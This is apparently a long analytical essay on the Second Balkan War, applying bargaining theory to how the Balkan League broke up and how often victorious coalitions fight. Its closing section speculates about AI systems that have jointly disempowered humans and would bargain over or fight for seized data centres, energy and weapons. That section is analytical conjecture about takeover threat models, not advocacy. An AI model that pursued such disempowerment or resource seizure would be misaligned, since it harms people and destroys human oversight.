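Bulgaria negotiated separately with the Ottomans. It had given up on Adrianople but tried to keep Kirk Kilisse, where it had won its first great victory. Savov, now a diplomat, argued that Bulgaria could not end the war without keeping at least one of the battlefields where its soldiers had died. The Ottoman delegate Mahmud Pasha answered, "What we have taken is ours." Serbia and Greece had made much the same argument to Bulgaria since the winter. The Ottomans kept both places under the Treaty of Constantinople, signed on 30 September. The two governments also exchanged nearly 47,000 Bulgarians from Ottoman Thrace for some 48,600 Muslims from Bulgarian Thrace.

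| State | Territory, before and after both wars | Population, before and after both wars | Losses in the second war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 48,300 to 87,780 km² | 2.9 to 4.5 million | 9,000 killed, 5,000 dead of disease, 36,000 wounded |
| Greece | 64,790 to 108,610 km² | 2.7 to 4.4 million | 2,563 killed, 188 missing, 19,307 wounded or sick |
| Montenegro | Up about 62% | 250,000 before; none given after | 240 killed, 961 wounded |
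| Romania | Up about 5% (6,960 km²) | Up by 286,000 | 1,600 dead of cholera |
| Bulgaria | Up about 16% | 4.3 million to between 4.4 and 4.7 million | 18,000 killed, 15,000 dead of disease, 60,000 wounded |
| Ottoman Empire | Lost nearly all its European land, then recovered eastern Thrace | None given | 4,000 dead of disease |

The areas for Serbia and Greece come from Anderson and Hershey's handbook, as does the lower figure for Bulgaria's population gain, 129,490 people. Other counts put the gain at about 400,000. The number of Bulgarian dead is more certain, because the 33,000 in the table plus about as many in the first war come close to the total in 1914-1918-online.

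Bulgaria ended up larger than in 1912 but much smaller than in June 1913. By attacking, it lost Adrianople and the rest of eastern Thrace, Shtip, Serres, Drama, Kavala and southern Dobruja, and it gained nothing from Serbia or Greece. Serbia and Greece each grew by well over half in territory and population. Romania took southern Dobruja without a battle, and the Ottomans recovered part of what they had lost.

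D'Estournelles denies that anyone gained. In a war of conquest, he writes, "Both victor and vanquished lose morally and materially," and he remarks bitterly that the manufacture of artificial legs was a new industry flourishing in the region. Schurman estimates that the two wars cost the belligerents at least $1.25 billion in direct military spending. But Serbia and Greece got the land they had fought for, and their governments evidently thought it worth the losses.

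### The alliances afterwards

Bulgaria wanted revenge and could no longer hope to get it through Russia. Radoslavov's government signed a secret treaty with the Ottomans in August 1914, only a year after they had retaken Adrianople from Bulgaria. In October 1915 Bulgaria joined the Central Powers (Germany and Austria-Hungary) and attacked Serbia.

Before 1913 Bulgaria was Russia's most important client in the Balkans, valuable because it was so close to Constantinople. According to 1914-1918-online, Bulgaria's defection left Serbia as Russia's only ally there. When Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia in July 1914, Russia had to protect it or lose its own position in the Balkans completely. In November 1914 Schurman thought the Balkan wars had turned out well for Russia, because it had kept the friendship of Greece, Serbia and Montenegro and was winning over Romania. He was partly right, since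 Romania joined Russia's side in 1916 and Greece in 1917. But neither was committed to fight for Russia in July 1914, and Russia had much less freedom to abandon Serbia than it would have had with Bulgaria as a second ally.

Greece and Serbia remained allies on paper. Serbia had insisted that their military convention cover an attack by Austria-Hungary, but when that attack came in 1914, Greece stayed neutral. It stayed out again when Bulgaria attacked Serbia in 1915, even though both countries had made the alliance with Bulgaria in mind. Venizelos wanted to honour the alliance and let British and French troops land at Salonika to help the Serbs, but King Constantine refused to go to war. Serbia's successor state, the Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes, cancelled the alliance in 1924 because Greece had signed an agreement on minorities with Bulgaria.

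## Why could the allies not settle without fighting?

The second war killed about 55,000 people and ended with borders that diplomats could have drawn in June without fighting. Political scientists treat such waste as the central puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that fighting always destroys something, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the division they expect the war to produce. He imagines two players sharing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

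An explanation of the war therefore has to show why the allies missed a settlement that was better for all of them. Bulgaria's strong desire for Monastir and the lack of a court that could stop it from attacking are not enough to explain this. Fearon accepts three reasons why sensible governments might miss such a settlement. They may be unable to trust each other to keep it. Each may know things about its own strength that the others don't, and have reasons to lie about them. Or what they are quarrelling over may be impossible to divide, though he doubts that this happens often. He leaves aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who leave others to suffer the consequences of their wars, but both may have mattered in 1913.

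### A promise that would not last

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one side cannot be trusted to keep the deal once it grows stronger. Suppose, as an invented example, that the disputed land yields 1 a year for ten years, or 10 in total, that the winner of a war takes all of it, and that war costs each side 1. Bulgaria has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.4 chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to Bulgaria and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to its rival, so both would prefer any split that gave Bulgaria between 5 and 7.

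If Bulgaria keeps the peace, it can receive at most this year's whole yield, which is 1. Nine years' yield then remains, and by fighting next year Bulgaria could expect 0.4 × 9 − 1 = 2.6. A rival that concedes only what it must will give Bulgaria 2.6. Peace is then worth at most 3.6, which is less than the 5 Bulgaria can expect from fighting now, so it fights. The rival would willingly promise it 5 or 6 today, but would have no reason to keep the promise next year. If Bulgaria's chance of winning stayed at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.4, it could expect 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4 from next year on. Peace could then be worth as much as 5.4, and Bulgaria would settle.

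A more generous rival could still save the peace in the first case. It could get 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4 by fighting next year, so it would lose nothing by leaving Bulgaria as much as 4.6, which would make peace worth up to 5.6 to Bulgaria. According to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), even generosity fails when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting, which is 2 here. If Bulgaria's chance were about to drop to 0.3, the rival's expected gain from war would rise by 2.3, from 3 to 5.3. Its best credible offer would then make peace worth only 4.7 to Bulgaria, so Bulgaria would fight.

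### Was time against Bulgaria?

Sofia had some reason to think so, because it had long known that its neighbours were combining against it. According to *L'Alliance balkanique*, the Bulgarian minister in Athens reported on 17 November 1912, only a month into Bulgaria's war with the Ottomans, that an agreement against Bulgaria was being planned.

Bulgaria also could not keep its army in the field for much longer. It had called up about one inhabitant in seven, and the troops wanted either to fight or to go home. Serbia and Greece also had large armies to pay for, but they already held the land. If everyone demobilised, Serbian officials would still govern Monastir, and Bulgaria could no longer force them out. Powell treats the cost of staying armed as a separate cause of war, since a state may attack a rival it could deter if deterring it indefinitely costs more than trying to eliminate it.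 He quotes President Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

The occupation was changing Macedonia as well. Mulaj's *War, and State Making at the End of Empire* describes many Christians in Ottoman Europe as having no settled nationality and often shifting their allegiance. A government that controlled the schools and churches could hope to turn such people into Serbs or Greeks. Gueshoff had already worried about this kind of loss under the Ottomans. Reports he trusted showed the number of Bulgarians in Macedonia falling from about 1.2 million to 1 million in the years before 1911. The figures were disputed even then, but his trust in them suggests he would have expected a few years of Serbian schooling in Prilep to reduce the number of Bulgarians there.

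The timing of Bulgaria's attack is a problem for this explanation. A state that fights because it is in decline should attack before the decline sets in, and by 29 June Serbia and Greece had been allies for four weeks. April would have been a better moment, but much of the Bulgarian army was still facing the Ottomans at Chataldzha. The peace of 30 May freed those troops to move west, so during June Bulgaria grew stronger in Macedonia while its diplomatic position got worse. By far the largest shift in power, the entry of Romania and the Ottomans, came after the attack and mostly because of it.

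Savov's order does not read like a plan for preventive war either, since he evidently expected to go on bargaining. Fearon describes this type of behaviour. If a government risks nothing by making a threat, the threat does not show that it is serious, because a government that is bluffing could make the same threat. To show that it is serious, a government may have to do something that carries a real risk of war, and sometimes war follows.

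The commitment problem probably explains Serbia's and Greece's conduct better than Bulgaria's. Powell discusses disputes over land that is itself a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights. Whoever gives up such land becomes weaker and may face further demands. Fearon found in later work that this need not cause war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, because the weaker side can keep giving way in small steps. War is more of a risk when giving up a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river line, would shift the balance sharply.

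If Serbia handed over the uncontested zone, which included Monastir and Ohrid, Bulgarian territory would separate Serbia from Greece and straddle the railway from Skopje to Salonika. The two smaller states could then no longer easily help each other. The Greek minister in London already feared that Monastir would not be Ferdinand's last demand, and a Bulgarian promise to stop there would not have reassured him much.

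In principle, states can avoid such problems by bargaining over power as well as land. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, models two states that can trade the means of fighting, and proves that no shift in power then leads to war, however large or sudden. The state that expects to grow stronger gives up part of its future strength, for instance by withdrawing troops, abandoning a weapons programme or accepting a demilitarised zone. One of his examples is the French order of 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border, which did not prevent the war. The Balkan allies could have sent their armies home together, or all withdrawn from the uncontested zone until the tsar had ruled.

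Chadefaux expects such bargains to be harder when third parties are involved, and the allies had several to worry about. Bulgaria could not disarm against Serbia without also weakening itself against Romania and the Ottomans. Serbia needed its army in case Austria-Hungary attacked. A withdrawal from the uncontested zone would also have been one-sided, because Serbia would have left towns it governed and Bulgaria almost nothing.

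### What Sofia got wrong

Bulgaria's commanders expected to win. Sass (2013), in *Second Balkan War Begins*, calls their strategy "ludicrously optimistic" and notes that their troops were exhausted. This assessment is a little unfair to the soldiers, who by late July were holding their own against three armies. The commanders' worst miscalculation was about the states that had not yet entered the war.

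The same example can be applied to a war on five fronts. Suppose Bulgaria puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but the true chance is 0.1 because Romania and the Ottomans will join in. Bulgaria expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from war, but the true expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. A rival that knows the true chance expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from war, so it will leave Bulgaria no more than 2. Bulgaria insists on at least 5, so the talks fail, even though any split that gave it between 0 and 2 would be better than war for both. This happens even if nobody's strength is going to change.

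The true figure also removes the motive for preventive war. If fighting now is worth nothing to Bulgaria, it gains nothing by attacking before it weakens, however fast it is declining. Fear of decline could lead Bulgaria to attack only because it overrated its strength in June. This is the main reason to rank misjudgement above the commitment problem as an explanation of Bulgaria's decision to attack.

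The frontiers that Serbia and Greece secretly agreed to on 5 May reflected what they wanted, but still left Bulgaria the port of Kavala. Neither state was asking for Adrianople or southern Dobruja. If Bulgaria had given in to its two rivals that month, it would have kept far more than it did under the treaties of Bucharest and Constantinople, which ended the war.

Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and put its own chances at about even, while Russian leaders felt almost sure of victory. Japan's leaders could not correct them without revealing their plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe them anyway.

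Bulgaria's rivals had secrets too, including the terms of the Greek-Serbian alliance and Romania's promise to intervene. But Sofia had heard about the alliance talks, and the danger from Romania was public knowledge. Mental Floss' *Origins of the Second Balkan War* recounts that Romania was already demanding Bulgarian territory while Serbian troops were helping Bulgaria besiege Adrianople. Both Sazonov and Romania itself had warned Sofia of the danger.

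A government may have good reason to ignore a warning like Romania's, because a state that wants concessions has an incentive to threaten war whether or not it means to fight. Fearon shows how this incentive misled Germany in July 1914. Russia said repeatedly that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had dismissed such warnings in advance as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Romania had already got Silistra by pressing its demands, so Bulgarian leaders may have taken its June warning as another attempt to win concessions.

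Bulgaria's leaders had less excuse for misreading Russia. Sazonov had broken with Daneff a few days before the attack, yet Savov's order still aimed to make Russia act faster. Hidden information can explain some of Sofia's errors, but much of the problem was overconfidence after a winning campaign. Anger probably also contributed. Even Kochovski, who usually defends his country, writes that an "infuriated" Bulgaria attacked Serbia.

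### Could Macedonia be shared?

Macedonia could be divided, since Bulgaria had agreed to one partition in 1912 and the Treaty of Bucharest imposed another. But many Bulgarians felt that it could not, and Kochovski expressed this by comparing it to the child brought before Solomon. If Macedonia had been literally indivisible, the allies might have had no compromise to find.

Fearon is sceptical of indivisibility as a general explanation for war, because states can usually add money or another issue to a deal until both sides are content. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and princes once routinely bought and sold provinces. Mafia families have drawn lots for building contracts to avoid a war. Fearon concedes that nationalism has made land harder to trade, but he attributes this more to domestic politics than to the land itself.

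The Balkan allies had made such a trade in 1912, when Milovanović gave up land in Macedonia and expected a port on the Adriatic. The great powers then ruined it. On 9 November Sazonov asked Bulgaria to make the Serbs understand that they had to renounce the coast. Serbia did so, and later complained that Bulgaria had not supported its claim. Gueshoff replies in *L'Alliance balkanique* that he had always offered to carry out Bulgaria's treaty obligations as far as possible. He may well have been right about the obligations, but he had no substitute for a port, while Greece had Salonika.

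Salonica, which both Greece and Bulgaria wanted, is a better candidate for an indivisible prize. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize does not explain war, because the two sides could draw lots for it. In the example, a draw that gave Bulgaria a 0.6 chance of winning everything would be worth 6 to Bulgaria and 4 to its rival, compared with 5 and 3 from fighting. War is also a lottery, but a more destructive one. States fight instead of drawing lots because the loser of a draw would still have an army and could refuse to hand over the prize. Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

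The logic is sound, but he overlooks a practical difficulty. A Greek or Bulgarian prime minister who announced that he had lost Salonika in a lottery would not have stayed in office long. Fearon notes a similar difficulty in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The rival candidates could have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that no country would have accepted it.

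Nationalism also made any partition less secure. Mulaj explains that western European states had centuries to make their populations fairly uniform before nationalism became a political force. The Balkan states were still forming then, and their peoples were much more mixed. Any border would leave some people outside the state that claimed them. A state that accepted a partition of Macedonia would therefore still have a reason to reopen it, and its neighbours knew this.

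### Officers, refugees and parliaments

A month after taking office in 1911, Gueshoff said in a speech that no government in a parliamentary country could fight public opinion. He was talking about relations with the Ottomans, but the remark applied equally to Macedonia. That November he told parliament that refugees from Macedonia and Thrace were filling some border districts with restless, agitated people, and that Bulgaria now had a Macedonian problem on its own soil. These refugees and their organisations were unlikely to forgive a government that left Ohrid to the Serbs.

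The army and the governing parties limited Gueshoff too. Nekljudov recalls urging him to settle with Greece. Gueshoff said that he entirely agreed and that King Ferdinand was not the obstacle, since as far as he knew the king was quite willing to come to terms with Athens. He blamed Daneff, some of Daneff's followers and the military, and said that in a coalition cabinet he could not break with Daneff over so serious a question. In his memoir, however, Gueshoff says that the king disapproved of arbitration with both Serbia and Greece. Ferdinand may have changed his mind, or Gueshoff may have been reluctant to accuse his king in front of a foreign diplomat.

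Powell models how domestic rivalry can cause a war that a united country would avoid. The group in power compares what it would get for itself from war and from a settlement, and winning a war may help it stay in power. Suppose that a settlement is worth 6 to the country and war is worth 5 on average, and that nobody gets anything if the war is lost. The group in power gets 80 per cent of the benefits if it stays in power and 20 per cent if it falls. If it has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a settlement and an 80 per cent chance of surviving a victory, the settlement is worth 2.3 to it and war 3.4. It therefore chooses war, although the country would do better to settle. The opposition would gain from promising to share power after a settlement, but the group in power has no reason to believe such a promise.

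Pašić was in nearly the same position, since his army was determined to keep Monastir. Venizelos took a similar risk when he offered Kavala to Bulgaria. In both countries, a leader who gave up land could expect trouble at home, while the whole population would have shared the benefits of peace.

The model fits the Bulgarian cabinet less well. Its ministers voted for arbitration on 22 June and tried to stop the attack on 30 June, so public opinion had not forced them to choose war. Ferdinand and Savov ordered the attack, and too little is known about their private reasoning to say whether they feared for their own positions. Domestic pressure probably did more damage earlier in the year, when it kept Gueshoff from taking up Greece's April offer.

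### Why the tsar could not settle it

On paper, the allies could already solve these problems through the tsar's arbitration. Powell compares states in a dispute to companies that choose arbitration to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. Arbitration works if the arbitrator gives each company about the same chance of winning as the court would, and if the loser cannot ignore the result. The tsar's arbitration met neither condition.

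Serbia's position was much stronger in June 1913 than when it signed the treaty, because it held the disputed land and had a Greek ally. An award based on the treaty would have given Serbia much less than it could expect to win by fighting, so Pašić would not submit to arbitration unless the treaty was revised first. Bulgaria would have received less from an award based on the military situation than Savov thought he could take. Each government was willing to accept arbitration on terms that decided the main question in its favour.

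Sazonov had not made clear which standard he would use. In a circular of 2 November 1912, which Gueshoff quotes, he wrote that the allies should divide the conquered land amicably among themselves "by right of occupation". He was defending their joint claim against the Ottomans, but Serbia and Greece could easily use the same phrase against Bulgaria. By June, the rumours in both capitals showed how little either side trusted Russia.

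Russia also could not easily enforce an arbitration award. It had no border with Serbia or Bulgaria, and although a fleet had been enough to settle the dispute over Scutari, Monastir was far inland. Russia could threaten to withdraw its friendship, which Serbia needed with Austria-Hungary next door. But Russia also needed Serbia, and would need it more if an unfavourable award drove Bulgaria towards Vienna, so the Serbs had reason to doubt that Russia would abandon them. Even if Serbia had obeyed, the dispute over Salonika would have remained open because the treaty did not bind Greece.

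### Was the League doomed?

*The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe* calls the League an "ill-begotten alliance" and argues that Bulgaria's dream of dominating the Balkans made war with its allies inevitable, even if Bulgaria had not attacked in June 1913. It presents the Bulgarian attack of 1915 as a repetition. But Bulgaria attacked in 1915 largely to recover what it had lost in 1913, so that attack is not evidence of what would have happened without the first defeat. The claim of inevitability is also hard to reconcile with the book's own account of Serbian opposition leaders accepting arbitration on the last evening of peace.

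Gueshoff takes the opposite view. In his foreword he blames the collapse on short-sighted chauvinists among the allied nations, which implies that wiser men could have kept the League together. Both writers had an interest in the view they took. If war was inevitable, Serbia did no harm by refusing to honour the treaty, while Gueshoff's view meant that the alliance he founded had not been bound to fail.

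*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies make war possible but don't guarantee it, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The events of late June fit this fairly well. Daneff was about to leave for the arbitration when two men issued an order that their own government tried to cancel the next day.

But a settlement was already unlikely by then. Pašić was claiming Prilep and Ohrid before the First Balkan War began, and neither his army nor his alliance with Greece gave him a reason to back down later. If Ferdinand and Savov had waited, the tsar might have issued his arbitration ruling in July. Serbia would probably have kept Monastir whatever he decided, and Bulgaria would then have had to choose between fighting and demobilising. War in 1913 was perhaps somewhat more likely than not even without the 29 June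 order to attack.

A war on five fronts was much easier to avoid. Bulgaria could have satisfied Greece with concessions in April, and possibly Romania in the winter, and then fought only Serbia, if anyone, with the treaty supporting its claims. By June those chances had mostly gone, and keeping the peace would probably have required Bulgaria to leave Monastir and Ohrid to Serbia, which no Bulgarian government had ever offered.

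## How fast was the break, and how typical is it of victorious coalitions?

Bulgaria attacked its allies 30 days after all the league's members signed the peace with the Ottomans. Measured from other events, the break took between four weeks and nine months. The table shows the number of days from each event to 29 June 1913, the night the attack began.

| Event | Date | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|
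| Pašić claims Prilep and Ohrid in a circular | 28 September 1912 | 274 |
| Serbia formally asks Bulgaria for compensation | 29 January 1913 | 151 |
| Adrianople falls | 26 March 1913 | 95 |
| Greece and Serbia sign the secret protocol | 5 May 1913 (probable date) | 55 |
| The allies and the Ottomans sign the Treaty of London | 30 May 1913 | 30 |
| Greece and Serbia sign their alliance | 1 June 1913 | 28 |

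Adrianople was the last big operation in which Bulgarians and Serbs fought the Ottomans side by side. About three months after that victory, they fought their first battle against each other. Their 1912 treaty gave them three months after making peace with the Ottomans to divide their conquests, and Bulgaria attacked with two of those months left.

The League had begun to break up well before the peace. Greece and Serbia were already negotiating on 8 March, while Serbian guns were still helping Bulgaria besiege Adrianople. If their secret protocol dates from 5 May, they agreed to support each other's frontiers against Bulgaria 25 days before any of the three made peace with the Ottomans in the Treaty of London. Their formal alliance came two days after the treaty, following weeks of negotiation.

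By early March 1913 Serbia and Greece held nearly all the land they wanted from the Ottomans, and their main worry was whether Bulgaria would let them keep it. Their war against the Ottomans was effectively over, although Bulgaria was still fighting. A common enemy may therefore stop holding a coalition together some time before that enemy formally gives up.

### Twelve coalitions out of 26

*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021) counts 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, or 46 per cent, at least two members later went to war with each other. The Balkan League is presumably one of the 12. Without it, the figure would be 11 out of 25, or 44 per cent.

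Twenty-six cases are too few for a precise estimate. If each coalition had the same chance of fighting among itself, independent of the others, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 29 to 65 per cent. Victors fight each other often enough that the League's war was not an anomaly.

The rate also applies to whole coalitions, and the rate for any two partners would be much lower. A coalition of four contains six pairs, and if each pair had a 10 per cent chance of ever fighting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fight would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Real pairs are not independent. Three of the League's six pairs fought in 1913, and Bulgaria was in all three.

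The count of 12 in 26 also doesn't show how soon the wars came, and with no time limit, almost any coalition of neighbours or great powers will eventually look fragile. Britain and Russia beat Napoleon together and next fought each other in the Crimea, some four decades later. Italy and Japan were among the winners of 1918 and were at war with Britain and the United States by the end of 1941. Italian nationalists did resent Italy's share of the spoils of 1918, but by 1940 the country had a fascist government and an alliance with Germany, so it is hard to blame that war mainly on the earlier settlement.

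Some of these states might also have fought even if they had never won a war together, as Serbia and Bulgaria did in 1885. Showing that shared victory itself makes war more likely would require comparing the 26 coalitions with similar groups of states that had not recently won a war. But a count of wars leaves out partners who became enemies without fighting each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1945.

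### How a strong loser can keep the victors together

Phillips and Wolford mainly ask why some of these coalitions last and others break. In their game-theoretic model, the balance of power among the victors may shift after the war, and the defeated side may try to reverse the result. A shift in power creates a commitment problem among the victors. But if the defeated side is powerful and wants revenge, the victors need each other to deter it. That need can make their promises to respect the postwar settlement believable and prevent a war among them that would otherwise be inevitable.

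The invented example of the disputed land can illustrate this. The land yields 1 a year for ten years, and each side loses 1 by going to war. Suppose Bulgaria's chance of beating its rival is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.1 next year. Suppose also that a defeated enemy does not attack while the victors are at peace, but has some chance of taking all the land if they fight each other.

With no such enemy, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to Bulgaria. Next year the rival could expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 from war, so Bulgaria cannot count on the rival to leave it more than 1.9 of the remaining 9. Even if Bulgaria also gets this year's whole yield of 1, peace is worth at most 2.9, so Bulgaria fights because it expects more from war.

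If the enemy now has an even chance of taking the land, fighting at once is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 2 to Bulgaria. The rival could also expect less from war next year, only 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 3.05, so it could leave Bulgaria as much as 5.95 and still prefer peace. Peace is then worth up to 6.95 to Bulgaria, and the two can settle.

| Enemy's chance of taking the land if the victors fight | Bulgaria's gain from fighting now | The most Bulgaria can get from peace |
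|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.95 |

An enemy with a 0.1 chance is too weak to prevent the war.

Phillips and Wolford found the same pattern in actual wars between former partners. War among coalition members was more likely when power shifted within the coalition, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. This finding should be treated cautiously because it depends on only 12 broken coalitions. A strong loser also tends to give up less land, which leaves the victors less to quarrel about, and with so few cases it is hard to separate this effect from deterrence.

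Both effects were probably at work after the defeat of Napoleon. According to Davis's *Victims of Success?*, a report for a NATO research fellowship, the victors let France keep its borders of 1790. Tsar Alexander thought a somewhat dangerous France would stop Prussia and Austria from acting independently in central Europe. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, feared that carving up France would provoke it and endanger the alliance. In November 1815 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain renewed their alliance, and in 1818 they admitted France to it. The Balkan allies instead took nearly all the Ottoman land in Europe, which left them a great deal to divide.

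The Ottomans could no longer easily reach Serbia or Greece, so neither country had much need of Bulgaria as a partner against the Ottomans. The Ottoman army restrained Bulgaria until the peace freed Bulgarian troops in Thrace, but by late June it no longer did, because Savov assumed that it would not dare to attack. A defeated enemy can keep the victors together only if the victors notice that it is still dangerous.

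### Partners with different aims

Some coalitions are more fragile from the start. Wolford argues in *The Politics of Military Coalitions* that states prefer partners who want similar things, but become less selective the more a partner would add to their military strength. They then have to offer the partner money, a share of the spoils or a say in strategy in return for its help. In his data, like-minded coalitions tend to keep cooperating longer after a victory than coalitions whose members want different things.

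The League was the less durable kind of coalition. Its members had chosen each other for their armies and ships. Together they were strong enough to beat the Ottomans, but Bulgaria and Greece had only postponed their disagreement over Salonika.

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) studied the same problem in a laboratory experiment, where participants formed alliances and could fight over the prize after defeating a joint enemy. Allies were more likely to fight if sharing peacefully would have given them unequal amounts. Letting them declare beforehand that they would not attack each other made no difference, because the declarations did not bind them.

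The experiment shows that allies may fight over unequal shares even without nationalism or a history of bloodshed. It cannot show how much unequal shares mattered in 1913, because its participants had no relatives in Monastir and no army refusing to leave it. The result for declarations also fits the peaceful assurances that Serbia and Greece gave Sazonov in the spring of 1913.

Alliances in the experiment also did worse against the outside enemy when their members expected a fight over the prize. The League, however, won quickly even though its members had good reason to expect a quarrel. Still, if the effect is common outside the laboratory, some coalitions lose because their members distrust each other, and a count of winners leaves them out. The 26 coalitions would then be more harmonious than the average coalition that goes to war.

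### Was the quarrel really about the spoils?

Davis doubts that victors usually fall out. He complains that scholars have repeated the idea for decades with little research behind it. William Riker argued that a coalition just large enough to win a total war becomes worthless once the losers are gone, because its members can then win only from each other. Davis examined great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and found only one, the alliance against Hitler, that broke up roughly as such theories predict. After the Crimean War, Britain, France and Austria signed a treaty to defend the settlement together. After the First World War, Britain and France argued bitterly over German reparations but never became enemies.

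His conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that 12 of 26 coalitions broke. He left out small and medium powers, and he asked whether an alliance collapsed in the wake of victory, whereas Phillips and Wolford counted wars between former partners. His best example of durability is the coalition against Napoleon, although Britain and Russia eventually fought each other.

In his view, victors fall out over politics, ideology or the principles of the postwar order, and seldom because one ally fears that another is gaining more. The Balkan allies argued about principles, but each chose the one that gave it the most land. Fear of another ally's gains clearly mattered in 1913, as King Peter's war proclamation showed, even if it mattered less among the great powers.

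The war between Prussia and Austria in 1866 is a closer comparison, because they too had just won land together. Early in 1864 they invaded Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish crown. On 30 October the Danish king ceded both duchies, along with the smaller duchy of Lauenburg, to Prussia and Austria jointly and agreed to accept whatever they decided to do with the land. The sultan later ceded his European lands to the Balkan allies in much the same way. In August 1865 Prussia took charge of Schleswig and Austria of Holstein, under an agreement that both saw as a way to gain time. They went to war in June 1866, about nineteen months after the peace with Denmark.

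Davis argues that the dispute over Schleswig and Holstein was a proxy for a larger conflict over who would unite Germany and on what terms. This is persuasive, since neither duchy was worth a war between two great powers. The Balkan allies, by contrast, fought mainly over Macedonia itself. Prussia and Austria also agreed on a division within ten months of their peace with Denmark, and the agreement lasted about ten more months. The Balkan allies were fighting each other within a month of their peace with the Ottomans, before the tsar had heard either side's case.

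## Would AI systems that had jointly disempowered humans fight over the division?

No AI system has ever disempowered humans, so any answer is conjecture. Nobody knows what goals such systems would have, how many would share the victory, or how well they could bargain. Writers on the subject have relied on bargaining theory, historical analogies and fictional scenarios. The Balkan League is another analogy, most useful for testing arguments that victorious AIs would surely settle, because the allies of 1912 still fought despite having a written agreement on the division, an arbitrator and recent experience of how destructive war was.

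### How similar are the situations?

| Feature | The allies in 1913 | A victorious AI coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Rival claims to the same resources | Three states claimed Macedonia | Likely, since computing power, energy and raw materials serve almost any goal |
| Gains held by whoever seized them | Serbian and Greek troops governed the towns they had taken | Likely at first, with each AI running the data centres, factories and weapons it had captured |
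| Fast shifts in power | New alliances and returning armies changed the balance within weeks | Possibly much larger, if AIs could improve themselves |
| No outside enforcer | Russia could judge but not easily compel | Humans could no longer enforce anything, so the AIs would have to build an enforcer |
| A partner strong enough to alarm the rest | Bulgaria | Depends on how evenly matched the AIs were |
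| Pressure from below | Armies, refugees and parliaments | Unknown |

The AIs' claims would probably overlap even if their final goals had nothing in common. The usual reason given is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Goldstein describes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it can achieve more with greater power, autonomy and resources. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to build telescopes would both want electricity and chips.

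AI systems' claims to resources would be easier to trade than the Balkan claims. Bulgarians wanted Ohrid itself, and an equal area of land elsewhere would not have satisfied them. One megawatt of electricity is as good as another, so an AI that gave up a data centre could accept a different one in exchange. But some AIs might have unlimited uses for resources and so always gain from taking more, whereas Montenegro wanted little beyond Scutari and a strip of land next to Serbia. If each AI could instead get most of what it wanted from a small share, it would have little reason to risk that share in a war.

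Captured data centres would also strengthen their owner faster than captured towns. Macedonia would have given Bulgaria more taxpayers and recruits over some years, while an AI might use captured chips at once to improve itself or design weapons. Powell's point about land that is a source of military strength would then apply to nearly everything the AIs had won.

A coalition presumably forms because no member can win alone. This limits how unequal its members can be but does not make them equal. Bulgaria was too weak to beat the Ottomans by itself but strong enough to frighten Serbia and Greece.

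The largest difference may be how much pressure leaders face from their own side. Pašić's soldiers refused to leave Monastir, and Gueshoff's coalition partners and the refugees in his country would not accept arbitration with Greece. An AI might be a single decision-maker, with no officer corps or electorate to punish it for a concession. But if it consisted of thousands of copies in different places, it could have trouble controlling them, as Daneff's cabinet had trouble controlling its generals.

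### Why they might fight

Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. He argues that both a commitment problem and disagreement about who would win are especially likely in such a conflict. His conclusions apply to war among AIs only where his reasons for them still hold.

The commitment problem arises because he expects AIs to keep getting stronger. Developers have made models predictably more accurate by adding data and computing power. Models have sometimes gained new abilities suddenly as they got larger, and AIs that help build better AIs might make progress faster and faster. So humans could not trust an AI to keep a bargain that reflected its present strength once it grew stronger. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because they leave the declining side less time to find allies, build up its own forces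 or negotiate a settlement.

The balance of power within a coalition of AIs would shift only if its members improved at different rates, but even small differences would add up quickly. If two AIs started out equal, and one doubled its strength every four months and the other every five, the faster one would have 60 per cent of their combined strength after one year and 70 per cent after two. The slower one could foresee this from the start. No Balkan state could have outgrown another at anything like that speed, so on this point the AIs would be in a worse position than the allies of 1913.

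The AI systems might agree to limit their own improvement. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would find it very hard to compromise on this, because any improvement that humans allowed would itself shift power to the AIs. The problem is milder among AIs, since one limit could apply to all of them and leave the balance of power unchanged. Chadefaux recommends this kind of bargain over power. Each AI would still gain by secretly breaking the limit, so they would need a reliable way to check on each other.

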